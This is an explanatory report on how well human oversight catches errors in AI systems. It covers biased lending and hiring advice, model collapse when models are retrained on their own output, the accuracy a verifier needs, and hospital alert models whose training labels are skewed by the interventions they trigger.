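Regulators' tests cover reviewers' power and knowledge fairly well but their intentions less thoroughly, and intentions are also harder to inspect. An officer may have the authority to overturn refusals, access to the whole file and an understanding of the model, and still approve every model output because the bank pays a bonus for speed.

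Gaube and 19 co-authors from computer science, psychology, law and other fields turn such conditions into a procedure. They treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for signs of trouble and intervenes once there are enough of them. The person can fail because a sign is unavailable, or because they overlook or misread it. More training would not help the loan officer who cannot see the file. If the officer could see the file but overlooked the false entry, a better layout or more time might help.

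They also divide oversight into layers. Real-time overseers correct single outputs, systemic overseers look for patterns across many outputs and can have the model retrained, and compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties. In the packaging site case, the quality team was the real-time layer, and the periodic review that found the fault was part of the systemic layer. Article 22 mostly concerns individual decisions, so an organisation could satisfy it with careful real-time review even if nobody looked for patterns.

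I find the framework's standard of success its most useful part. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, not by whether a suitable person was present. They tried their template for documenting oversight on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The exercise exposed gaps in roles and responsibilities, but did not test whether oversight designed this way catches more errors. They also accept, citing the policy scholar Ben Green, that in some settings people may be unable to oversee a system at all.

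### Professionals who oversaw a biased system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals who could reject biased advice would keep the bias out of their decisions. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) report the experiment in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* and describe the models in more detail in a conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

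The researchers first recruited 528 people in Germany and Italy to play job and loan applicants. Each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Each also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. The "fair" models excluded gender and nationality.

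The team then asked 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking to pick one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. The team told those with advice which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Those with advice could reject any recommendation. All the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed.

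The professionals often went against the model's ratings. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair models no more than the generic ones. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

The professionals lost money by not always following the generic model. Lenders who decided alone got back 109 points on average, no better than if they had picked applicants at random. Lenders who used the generic model got back 110, but would have got 120 by always following it. In hiring, the applicants whom professionals chose with the generic model completed about 60 sums, compared with 65 for those the model recommended. These gaps may be overestimated, because the team did not test the models on a separate group of applicants.

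Even so, the generic model's bias affected their choices. Professionals who used it chose Italians less often than those who decided alone. The accounts of its effect on gender differ. According to the report's summary and the conference paper, the model turned a preference for women into a bias against them. According to the report's detailed results, it mainly weakened the preference for women, and the reversal appeared among male professionals. In both accounts, the advice moved choices towards men. The fair models removed the gender preference, but German professionals who used them still favoured Germans over Italians.

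Advice that people follow 55% of the time can have this effect because the generic model always favored the same gender and nationality, so small effects added up. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain a German and an equally good Italian, and professionals would have chosen the German half the time without advice. If the advice raises that to 55%, they choose 550 Germans and 450 Italians. Nobody could see this pattern in a single choice, and each professional made only 12.

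These were human decisions under the usual legal tests, because the professionals had full authority, saw the same characteristics as the model and clearly did not routinely accept its advice. It would be hard to argue that they "drew strongly" on it. Article 22 would probably not apply, even though the discriminatory advice still influenced who got the job or the loan. The legal test can identify reviewers who have no influence, but those with plenty of it may still let errors through or add their own.

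The experiment also casts doubt on whether asking reviewers can prove that their review was meaningful. How much professionals said they had relied on the AI was not significantly related to how far they followed it. They also rated the generic and fair models equally fair, despite the warning. A signed statement that a reviewer exercised independent judgement is therefore probably weak evidence.

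These findings may not generalise far. The study used a task of adding up numbers rather than a real job, and its professionals had no information that the generic model lacked, whereas a real recruiter can call a referee or talk to the applicant. Using gender and nationality also made the models more accurate on the team's data (about 92%, compared with 85% for the fair models), so people whose pay depended on performance had a financial reason to follow biased advice. An employer who faces discrimination claims has reasons to resist such advice. However, the 13 professionals whom the team interviewed afterwards saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, so an employer that wanted the biased result might well get it.

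The interviewees asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend both, along with regular monitoring of the outcomes that people and AI produce together. A bank, for example, could compare how often men and women with similar files get loans. Like the comparison of sites at the drug company, this would expose a consistent bias but not the false entry in one applicant's file. For that, the bank would still need someone who can open the file and change the decision.

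## Models retrained on their own output, with and without a checker

Self-learning drift can occur when, for example, a bank trains its next scoring model on its past decisions, including wrong refusals. Researchers have studied a simple form of this loop, in which each model trains on data produced by the previous one. Their work shows what goes wrong when nobody checks the data and gives some idea of how good a checker has to be. Most of the experiments use small models, and the theorems use even simpler ones, so the results are a better guide to how models degrade than to how fast a commercial product would degrade.

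### How rare cases disappear

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe two stages of model collapse, their term for what happens when models are retrained on their own output without a check. In early collapse, the model loses rare cases. In late collapse, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less.

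Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose a finding appears in 1 of every 1,000 X-ray reports, and a perfect model of those reports generates 1,000 new ones. On average, one will contain the finding, but there is a 37% chance that none will. A model trained on reports without the finding has no evidence that it exists, so neither that model nor any later one can bring it back. If the finding survives the first round, it faces a similar risk in the next. The chance of losing it within five rounds is about 73%. Common findings last much longer, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that if each model reproduces its training sample exactly, every output eventually becomes the same. They also prove that the variation in bell-shaped distributions shrinks to zero.

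Real models add errors of their own, because a model may be too simple to represent the data or its training may fail to find the best fit. The next generation is trained on these mistakes and adds more, so a collapsing model produces false content as well as losing parts of the original data.

Shumailov and colleagues found that the output of OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, degraded when they repeatedly retrained it on its own text. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it write a continuation of every passage, fine-tuned the next generation on those continuations, and repeated the process. Given a passage about who designed medieval church towers, the first model wrote a muddled paragraph about church architecture, and generation 9 wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

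### Keeping the original data

When the team kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, performance fell only slightly. This suggests that keeping some original text could limit the decline without a reviewer. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that earlier studies had mostly thrown away the old data in each round, whereas developers usually add new data to what they already have.

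Researchers trained small language models on simple children's stories, then trained further rounds of models using the output. When each round's output replaced the previous data, the models' error on the original kind of story rose from round to round. When the researchers added the output to the existing data, the error stayed level or fell. Error still rose, though more slowly, when they used only synthetic data and let it grow at the same pace, so the larger dataset was not the main reason for the difference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment, so the benefit seems to come from keeping some data that the retrained models did not produce, whether a person or another model wrote it.

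In linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship, each round of retraining adds some sampling noise. If the model's new output replaces the earlier data, every round adds about the same amount of noise, so the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the new output is added to the earlier data, round *i* supplies only 1/*i* of the total, and its noise adds to the error in proportion to 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the error stays bounded however many rounds there are.

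A model whose error stays bounded can still lose rare cases. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained an image model on 200,000 photographs of faces. When data accumulated over the rounds, the generated faces still varied in broad features such as gender, but the model no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories. Its error also kept rising, though far more slowly than when new data replaced the old. The team defines collapse as error getting notably worse over the rounds, so a model can avoid collapse and still lose details that a hospital would need.

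Researchers disagree about how severe model collapse is. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) notes later analyses that tie collapse to strong assumptions and expect weaker effects in realistic training. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, regard it as practically irreversible. They recommend keeping a core of human data in every round, recording how each synthetic item was produced, and returning to the last stable version when variety falls. For medical, legal and financial tasks, they would limit synthetic data to 10% of the training set, compared with 60% to 90% for low-risk creative work. The studies they review support varying the limit by task, but the 10% figure looks like their own rule of thumb.

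A clinic where every doctor uses an AI scribe would struggle to stay under that limit. Almost all its new notes start as model output, so it would have to keep notes from before the scribe or pay doctors to write some from scratch. It would also need to know which notes the scribe drafted, and a signed note looks the same whether a doctor or the scribe drafted it.

Keeping the original data also fails to correct the first model's mistakes. If that model learned something false from a small dataset, adding its output to the data gives the next model no evidence against the error. Correcting it requires information that the first model doesn't have.

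### What a verifier adds

A verifier can supply that information even if it produces no answers of its own. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 200,000 examples to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space, for five-by-five matrices. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 1% of the true values.

By default, the model was right 20.2% of the time. It then produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix. Using the true solution to pick the best candidate raised accuracy to 60.4%, while picking the candidate the model rated most probable gave 19.2%, slightly below the default. The candidates often included a correct answer, but the model's probability ratings did not identify it. The 60.4% is an upper limit for a verifier choosing among those candidates, because it relied on the true solution, which human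 reviewers do not usually have.

Next, the team trained new models on answers the first one had generated. A model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the first, despite having 50 times as many examples. When a perfect filter kept only the correct answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

Few verifiers are perfect, so Feng and colleagues also worked out how many mistakes one can make. Their theorem covers tasks with two possible labels. As before, *e* is the model error rate, and φ and ψ are the shares of correct and wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. Retraining succeeds if *e* is below the breakdown point

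e* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and fails if *e* is above it.

The formula for the breakdown point comes from comparing the two terms in the residual-error formula. Accepted right labels outnumber accepted wrong ones as long as (1 − *e*)φ > *e*ψ, which rearranges to *e* < φ/(φ + ψ). The right-hand side is another way of writing the breakdown point, at which the residual error is exactly one half.

A verifier with φ = 0.9 and ψ = 0.4 accepts 90% of right labels and 40% of wrong ones, and its breakdown point is 0.9/1.3, or about 0.69. If 600 of 1,000 labels are wrong, it accepts 360 right labels and 240 wrong ones, and retraining succeeds. If 750 are wrong, it accepts 225 right labels and 300 wrong ones, and retraining fails. With no filter, φ and ψ are both 1 and the breakdown point is 0.5. A perfect verifier has a breakdown point of 1.

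The model trained on 360 right labels and 240 wrong ones reaches 100% accuracy, although 40% of its training labels are wrong. The model trained on 225 right labels and 300 wrong ones reaches 0%, because it learns the opposite of the truth. These extremes depend on the idealised assumptions that there are only two labels, that the verifier accepts or rejects each item independently of the others, and that the data are unlimited. Under those conditions, wrong labels behave like random noise in a very large poll, where a 60% majority identifies the winner as reliably as a unanimous vote.

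Real mistakes tend to cluster. The drug company's deviation tool rated every deviation at the packaging site medium or low, including those that should have been rated high. Suppose such mistakes made up 5% of the company's ratings, far below any breakdown point. The error rate among serious deviations at that site would still be 100%, and a new model trained on the approved ratings would learn never to rate a deviation there high. An organisation using the formula would have to apply it separately to each kind of case, which it could not do for kinds it had not thought of.

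The theorem also offers little guidance on models that are usually right. A model that errs 10% of the time has an error rate below 0.5, so its developer could apparently retrain it without checks. In practice, data are limited and mistakes are not random, so relying on this result would be a considerable risk.

The eigenvalue results differed from the theorem in the other direction. Feng and colleagues tested verifiers that accepted every correct answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones. With the largest dataset, the retrained model overtook the first model at a breakdown point of around 0.65, where the verifier accepted roughly 54% of wrong answers. The team considers this close to the theorem's prediction, but the first model was wrong about 80% of the time, so the theorem would have required a verifier that accepted fewer than 25% of wrong answers. Near misses may explain the difference.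 About 67% of the first model's answers were within 2% of the correct value, so many answers marked wrong were still useful for training.

The breakdown point is probably more useful for comparing verifiers than as a pass mark. In all the team's experiments, verifiers with higher breakdown points produced better models. If the physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues accepted about 70% of erroneous replies and, say, 90% of correct ones, their breakdown point would be 0.56, only slightly better than the 0.5 for no filter or for a reviewer who defers to the model.

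A language model's skill at a task is a poor guide to its skill at checking that task. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 to summarise news articles and had different models choose which of its summaries to train on. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, measured by word overlap with human-written ones, but its choices were about as useful as a random selection. Llama-2's own choices worked better, perhaps because it tended to choose summaries that were easy to learn from. Self-selection could help here, unlike in the eigenvalue experiment, because Llama-2 was choosing among summaries of articles that it had mostly not trained on. If people are similar, a hospital should not assume that the doctors who write the best notes are the best at checking a scribe's drafts, and would have to measure both pass rates.

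### What happens after many rounds

Feng and colleagues retrained each model only once. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied repeated retraining. They found that filtering the data with a verifier can improve a model quickly, but that repeated retraining makes the model converge on the verifier's beliefs, including any that are wrong.

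The simplest case in the proof is estimating an average. Suppose the true average of some blood measurement is 50, but a few real samples give an estimate of 56. The model generates new values around 56 with a standard deviation of 10, the verifier accepts only values between 40 and 64, and the average of the accepted values becomes the next estimate. Because the verifier rejects more high values than low ones, the estimate falls to about 53.6. It then falls to 52.6 and 52.2 in further rounds and settles at 52, the midpoint of the verifier's range, where the verifier rejects equally many values on each side.

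The error has fallen from 6 to 2. But if the estimate from the real samples had been 51, the same verifier would also have moved it to 52 and doubled the error. In the long run, a verifier helps only if its bias is smaller than the error the model started with. An organisation that improves its model while keeping the same reviewers could therefore reach a point where retraining on their approvals makes the model worse.

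The speed of convergence depends on the contraction factor, ρ. In each round, the expected distance between the estimate and the verifier's midpoint shrinks to at most ρ times what it was. When the model is estimating an average, ρ is the share of the variance that would remain if the verifier's range were centred on the model's estimate and the verifier discarded everything outside it. In the example, the range extends 1.2 standard deviations to each side, so ρ ≈ 0.39, and the distance from the midpoint falls from 4 to about 1.6, 0.6 and 0.2 over three rounds.

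A strict verifier that accepts only values within half a standard deviation of its midpoint has ρ ≈ 0.08, and the model's estimate moves to that midpoint almost at once. A lenient one that accepts values within three standard deviations has ρ ≈ 0.97, and about three-quarters of the initial distance to the midpoint remains after ten rounds. Strictness affects only how fast the estimate reaches the midpoint. With no verifier, ρ is 1 and nothing pulls the estimate in any direction.

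For linear regression with many parameters, the theorem takes the form

expected squared distance after *k* rounds ≤ ρ^(2*k*) × initial squared distance + sampling noise

where the distance is between the model's parameters and the verifier's beliefs about them. The noise disappears in the long run only if the verifier accepts more and more items from round to round.

The early gains come from the verifier discarding implausible values, which reduces the variance of an estimate from a small sample. However, the verifier also introduces its own bias. In a simulation with 100 real and 800 synthetic data points, one round of retraining improved the estimate when this bias was small and made it worse when the bias was large.

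One case in the proof is more worrying for human review. If the verifier rejects values that are too high but never values that are too low, the estimate does not settle, and whatever limit is chosen, some later estimates fall below it. Doctors who check AI-drafted notes may face a similar problem, because omissions are harder for them to spot than inventions. If they rejected drafts for inventions but hardly ever for omissions, an AI scribe trained on the approved drafts might leave out more and more. This is only an analogy, since a clinical note is not a number, but it is a reason to measure catch rates for omissions and inventions separately.

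### Digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues tested their theory on a model that generates images of handwritten digits, which they trained on only 500 real images. A second network, trained to distinguish real images from generated ones, served as the verifier. In each round, they kept the 10% of generated images of each digit that the verifier rated most realistic, and retrained the model on those.

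After 40 rounds with the verifier, the generator reached a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 21.17. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones (lower is better). A generator trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56. Without the verifier, the images degenerated badly. Xie and Hu's claim that collapse is inevitable without real data in the training set therefore seems to hold only for retraining loops with no effective filter.

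The strongest verifier had trained on all 60,000 images, and its choices passed on what it had learned to the generator, so the result does not mean that 500 images are as useful as 60,000. Verifiers trained on fewer images produced smaller gains, and the weakest led to an early plateau or a decline. When the generator also started with all 60,000 images, filtering no longer improved its FID, though it still prevented collapse.

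A second measure, the negative ELBO, showed the verifier's bias. It estimates how poorly a model accounts for real images, so lower is again better. The score improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds, then worsened to about 111, compared with 92 for a generator trained on all the real images. Meanwhile the digits became sharper, because the verifier judged whether they looked real and could not reward variety. A team that looked only at the images would have missed the decline.

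The theory also held for news summaries, though this test was easier. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, and ran 15 rounds of retraining, each on the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. Without the filter, they fluctuated around the starting level, with no obvious collapse. The filter had access to the human-written summaries, and the team graded the model with the same word-overlap score, so a bias in that score, such as one towards stock phrases, would have looked like an improvement.

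### When the filter removes good outputs

Even a verifier with access to the correct answers can be too strict. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, analysed a verifier that accepts only answers with an error below a set threshold, and found that lowering the threshold sometimes makes the retrained model worse. Fewer answers pass, and those that do may come mainly from questions the model already answers well. For example, if a hospital trained its scribe only on drafts that doctors approved unchanged, the training data might include many routine visits but few of the complicated ones where the scribe most needs to improve.

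Strict checking works best when the model's answers vary a lot. The model then sometimes gives a good answer by chance to a question it usually gets wrong, and the verifier keeps that answer to train the next model. Under these conditions, repeated rounds shrink the initial error geometrically if the developer retrains the whole model. Developers often save money by updating only part of it, and mistakes in the unchanged part then limit the improvement.

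Sheen and Zhou also point out that Yi and colleagues' theory uses inputs in a few fixed directions, which reduces the problem to a set of separate averages like the one above. Sheen and Zhou's own analysis allows more general inputs, but it is still about linear regression and assumes an unbiased verifier.

People also choose between outputs that are all acceptable. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each request, and users pick one to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) note in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that a public dataset of Midjourney images contains only the enlarged ones. They prove that if each new model trains only on such choices, the average rating rises to the highest level the first model could reach, and all outputs that people like less disappear.

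Even a slight preference among reviewers can nearly eliminate a writing style over repeated retraining. Suppose an AI scribe writes notes in two equally accurate styles, each half the time. For each visit, the doctor sees two drafts and keeps one, choosing the first style 60% of the time when the drafts differ in style. If each new model reproduces the styles in the proportions that doctors kept, the second style's share falls from 50% to 11% after ten rounds and to about 1% after twenty. The doctors' catch rate would not reveal this change, because none of the discarded drafts was wrong. This gives developers another reason to filter out edits that reflect personal taste, as Jeong and colleagues did with the hospital summaries.

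Retraining a model on preferred images can change which subjects it depicts. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a model retrained on preferred images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, produced more and more aeroplanes, the class with the highest rating. Ferbach and colleagues proved that mixing in real data keeps the model within a bounded distance of the original data. However, this does not remove the bias towards what people prefer, and it does not reliably protect against sabotage. When someone chose images maliciously, adding a limited amount of real data was not enough to undo the damage.

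### From machine verifiers to human reviewers

The verifiers in these experiments were answer keys, formulas and other models. Yi and colleagues say a verifier could be a person, and Ferbach and colleagues use a standard formula for how people choose. But neither team tested its theory on people reviewing outputs round after round, so applying the results to human reviewers is an inference.

A doctor who was present at the visit is, in some respects, a reasonable verifier of an AI scribe's notes. The doctor has information that the scribe lacks, which is what makes a verifier useful. Doctors will also have different biases, and a model trained on all their approvals might end up near the average of their beliefs. That would cancel out individual quirks, but not a habit that most of them learned in the same hospital.

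The theorems also assume that the verifier applies the same rule in every round, whatever the model produces. But people get tired, change jobs and change their minds, and the model's answer may influence what they believe. In the blood measurement example, a reviewer who had seen the estimate of 56 might come to see values around 56 as normal and raise the accepted range. The estimate would then settle above 52, and the reviewer's approvals would look like independent support for it.

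## Hospital models that learn from decisions they influenced

A hospital model can drift without training on its own output. Suppose a model warns that a patient is about to deteriorate, a doctor acts on the warning, and the hospital records what happened. If the next version trains on that record, it learns from an outcome that the previous version helped cause. Every entry may accurately describe what the doctor did and how the patient fared, so checking the record against the ALCOA properties would reveal no problem.

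Sometimes the doctor's decision is the label, the answer that the model's next version learns to predict. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) points out that some recorded outcomes depend on which investigations staff started or how they documented the case. If a hospital counts an infection as suspected once somebody orders a blood culture, an alert that prompts the order will look correct whether or not the patient is infected.

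In other cases, the decision changes what happens to the patient. A doctor who believes a wrong prediction of death may switch the patient to palliative care, and if the patient then dies, the false alarm is recorded as a correct prediction. A doctor who believes a correct prediction may treat the patient early and prevent the death, so the prediction is recorded as a false alarm. Retraining on the palliative cases produces a model that raises too many alarms, and retraining on the successful treatments produces one that raises too few.

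### An alert through two updates

Suppose 40% of patients with a certain combination of fast breathing and abnormal blood results deteriorate if nobody intervenes, and a hospital's alert sounds when a model predicts a risk above 25%. The first version of the model trained on 1,000 such patients from before the alert existed, of whom 400 deteriorated, so it predicts a risk of 40% and the alert sounds. Over the next year, another 1,000 such patients arrive. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent 60% of the deteriorations, so the hospital records 160 instead of 400.

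At the first update, the developer trains on both groups. Of these 2,000 patients, 560 deteriorated, so the second version predicts 28% and the alert still sounds. Staff do equally well in the second year, when 160 of another 1,000 patients deteriorate. At the second update the total is 720 of 3,000, or 24%, and the third version raises no alert. New patients are as sick as earlier ones were, so 400 of the next 1,000 will deteriorate unless staff have learned to spot the pattern themselves.

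Nobody made a mistake in this example. The third version's 24% combines two different risks, 40% without the alert and 16% with it, and matches neither. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) identifies this as a general problem with replacing a score that already drives interventions.

Keeping the original data only delays the failure here, although it did much to prevent collapse in the experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues. A developer who trained on the latest year alone would get 16% at the first update, and the alert would stop firing a year earlier. Deteriorations would then reappear in the record, and the next version would trigger the alert again.

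The 60% figure is deliberately high. If staff prevented only 10% of the deteriorations, the prediction would fall from 40% to 38%, then to about 37%, and never below 36%. The size of the problem therefore depends on how often an alert changes the outcome.

### False alarms that come true

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated the palliative case with records of 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, where about 10% of the patients died. They trained models to predict death and updated them yearly on data running to 2019. When a model wrongly predicted that a patient would die, a simulated clinician followed the prediction with a set probability. If the clinician followed it, the team changed the recorded outcome to death. They left out the opposite error, assuming that a patient who would die despite treatment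 would do so whatever the model predicted.

Each model began by wrongly flagging 20% of survivors. Out of 1,000 patients, about 100 would die anyway, and the model would wrongly flag 180 of the other 900. If clinicians followed every prediction, the next version would train on 280 recorded deaths, including 180 caused by the previous version. The team reset the alarm threshold after each update to keep the false positive rate at 20% on the recorded data, but the rate kept rising when measured against true outcomes.

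This leaves hospitals with a dilemma about whether to update their models. When the recorded outcomes were clean, a model updated every year did much better than one trained on the first two years and never changed. With the feedback loop, the unchanged model did better.

AUC, the usual measure of accuracy, may not reveal the problem. It is the probability that a model gives a random patient who dies a higher risk score than a random survivor. In one test, AUC stayed stable over 50 updates while the false positive rate climbed, because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order but scored more of them above the threshold.

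The damage was smaller when clinicians followed the model less often. The team simulated some clinicians with fixed levels of trust, from 50% to 100%, and others whose trust fell as the model's false positive rate rose. Adjusting trust this way slowed the loop for one type of model but not for a random forest. The random forest's threshold rose so quickly that its false positive rate on the original training data fell, so the simulated clinicians trusted it more.

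The team let even the sceptical clinicians see the model's error rate on clean data, an advantage that real clinicians lack. In a real intensive care unit, a false alarm that staff acted on looks like a correct prediction, so the model could seem more trustworthy after each update.

A follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), varied the share of false alarms that become recorded outcomes. It compared a model that wrongly flagged 20% of survivors, with simulated reviewers correcting half of those errors before they reached the record, with a model that used a stricter threshold and wrongly flagged 10%, with no errors corrected. Both corrupted about the same number of labels at the first update, but the model with reviewers deteriorated considerably less. A stricter threshold removes only borderline errors, whereas the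 reviewers corrected errors at random, including some that the model had made with high confidence.

That is a good argument for human review, but it depends on the randomness. If real reviewers mostly overrule borderline predictions and accept confident ones, they leave the same errors as a stricter threshold would, and the advantage disappears.

Developers can slow the loop through their choice of threshold, model and training data. On the intensive care data, the threshold with the best initial F1 score, which balances missed deaths against false alarms, wrongly flagged 19% of survivors. A threshold that wrongly flagged 9% did better in the long run. When there were many false alarms, large neural networks deteriorated faster than simple models because they could fit the false labels more closely. Frequent updates did extra harm only when the developer discarded old data.

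Software was poor at finding the corrupted labels afterwards. Adam and colleagues tried three methods for spotting mislabelled cases on income and credit data. Labels corrupted by the feedback loop were harder to find than random errors, and on the credit data no method beat chance. This is unsurprising, since labels that the model caused fit its predictions.

### Alerts that work

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) used data on 130,000 patients from two hospital systems to simulate what happens when staff act on a model's correct predictions. When 5% of the model's correct warnings of death led staff to prevent the death, its AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74 after one retraining. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, fell from 0.44 to 0.27. A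 medical journal published the study in 2023, with a loss of specificity ranging from 9% to 39%, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time in clinical settings* (2023).

Specificity fell as staff prevented more deaths, but most of the fall came with the first 5%. Averaged over all the updates, it was 0.60 with no interventions, 0.48 when staff prevented 5% of the predicted deaths and 0.41 when they prevented 50%. The first drop may be so large because the team also assumed that staff would neglect some patients whom the model had correctly judged safe, and changed 1% of those patients' outcomes to death. If a tenth of patients die, that changes about four labels per 1,000 patients, roughly as many as successful treatment changes at the 5% rate. Because these extra deaths are among people who look healthy, a model that has to catch 90%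 of deaths must then flag many more healthy-looking people. Good treatment alone therefore probably doesn't explain the fall in specificity.

One model can also contaminate the training data for another, whose developers might not know the first model exists. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that used a model to predict kidney injury and later developed a separate one to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. When staff in the simulation prevented half of the kidney injuries that the first model correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths no longer appeared in the data, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

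When both models were in use, acting on one model's prediction could change the patient's condition enough to make the other's obsolete. Staff who acted on 10% of the correct predictions invalidated 259 of them across the two models, while staff who acted on 75% invalidated 12,803.

The best evidence on the size of these effects comes from a study of CHARTwatch, a deterioration alert used on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment into clinical practice*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had expected 36, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34, and their agreement was associated with what they did next.

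The team then simulated retraining at various rates of successful intervention, of which 10% was the closest to what they had observed. For CHARTwatch, they estimated that any one retraining would change AUC by less than 2%, but that the losses would add up over time. This change is much smaller than the fall from 0.82 to 0.74, and the estimate deserves more weight because it is based on how real staff responded. But these clinicians disagreed with a third of the alerts, and a hospital whose staff followed nearly all of them could contaminate its records faster.

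Successful treatment can also make a model look less accurate than it is to the people monitoring it. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, keeping the model's true accuracy constant. When the model raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the share of adverse outcomes it seemed to catch was about 40% too low, and the share of its alerts that seemed correct was about 65% too low. A hospital could therefore retrain or scrap a model that was working. The bias grows as clinicians trust the model more, and Ansari and colleagues note that an existing statistical test for declining performance also becomes less effective.

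### When the reviewer moves towards the model

Diagnostic models should be safer, because treatment cannot change what a patient had at the time of the scan. Vaid and colleagues consider them immune to this kind of label change. But a radiologist who sees the model's answer before recording the diagnosis may write something closer to that answer.

In the theorem by Yi and colleagues, each round of retraining shrinks the gap between the model and the verifier's beliefs by a factor ρ, as long as those beliefs stay fixed. The following extension to a reviewer who defers is this report's own and is only a toy. Suppose that in each round the reviewer moves a share *d* of the way towards the model before judging its output. The distance left between them is 1 − *d* of the original gap, and retraining closes a share 1 − ρ of that distance. The gap to the reviewer's independent beliefs therefore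 shrinks by the factor

1 − (1 − ρ)(1 − *d*) = ρ + (1 − ρ)*d*

With ρ = 0.5, five rounds have these results:

| Deference (*d*) | Factor per round | Gap left after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 59% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% |

A reviewer who defers completely has no effect on the model, however many outputs they check. Deference does less harm when the model is closer to the truth than the reviewer, because deferring then slows the spread of the reviewer's own mistakes.

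The formula assumes that the reviewer returns to the same independent beliefs before each round. If the model's output changes those beliefs permanently, the reviewer and the model agree sooner, but on a wrong estimate. Suppose an experienced nurse correctly estimates a patient group's risk at 40%, the model estimates it at 20%, and *d* is 0.8. In the first round, the nurse moves to 24% and retraining moves the model to 22%. After the second, they are at 22.4% and 22.2%, and they settle at about 22.2%. The nurse then sees nothing to correct, although almost nine-tenths of the model's original error remains.

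Clinicians' deference to AI is a problem for plans to use their disagreement as training data. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes training clinical AI on the occasions when clinicians override it. It treats an area of medicine as approximately solved once more and less capable clinicians both override at the same low rate. Good recommendations would produce that pattern, but so would clinicians who had all learned to defer.

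### Labels that do not depend on the model

A hospital can measure deference if it asks for the clinician's opinion before showing the prediction. Adam and colleagues suggested recording opinions immediately before and after the clinician sees it, for a random sample of patients to avoid disrupting the ward. If a doctor estimates 40%, sees the model's 20% and then estimates 30%, *d* is 0.5 for that case. The first opinion can also serve as a label that the model did not influence. *Silent trials*, in which a model runs without showing its predictions to anyone, can't measure deference because clinicians have no prediction to follow.

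An independent opinion does not show what would have happened without treatment. To find out, the hospital could withhold the model's output for randomly chosen patients. Ansari and colleagues object that once staff rely on a model, withholding it may put those patients at risk. In the worked example, about 40 of 100 patients would deteriorate if the alert were withheld, enough to show that the third version's 24% is too low. But about 24 of those 40 would have stayed well with the alert, so an ethics committee would have good reason to refuse the experiment.

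Other methods are less burdensome, but each has a weakness. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (2025) builds on regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above a treatment threshold with similar patients just below it. Nobody loses an alert they would otherwise have had, but the comparison provides little information about the sickest patients, who are far above the threshold. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate the treatment's effect separately and use it to correct the model's scores. This recovered the true figures in their simulations, but it relies on the untestable assumption that no unrecorded factor influences both who gets treated and who deteriorates.

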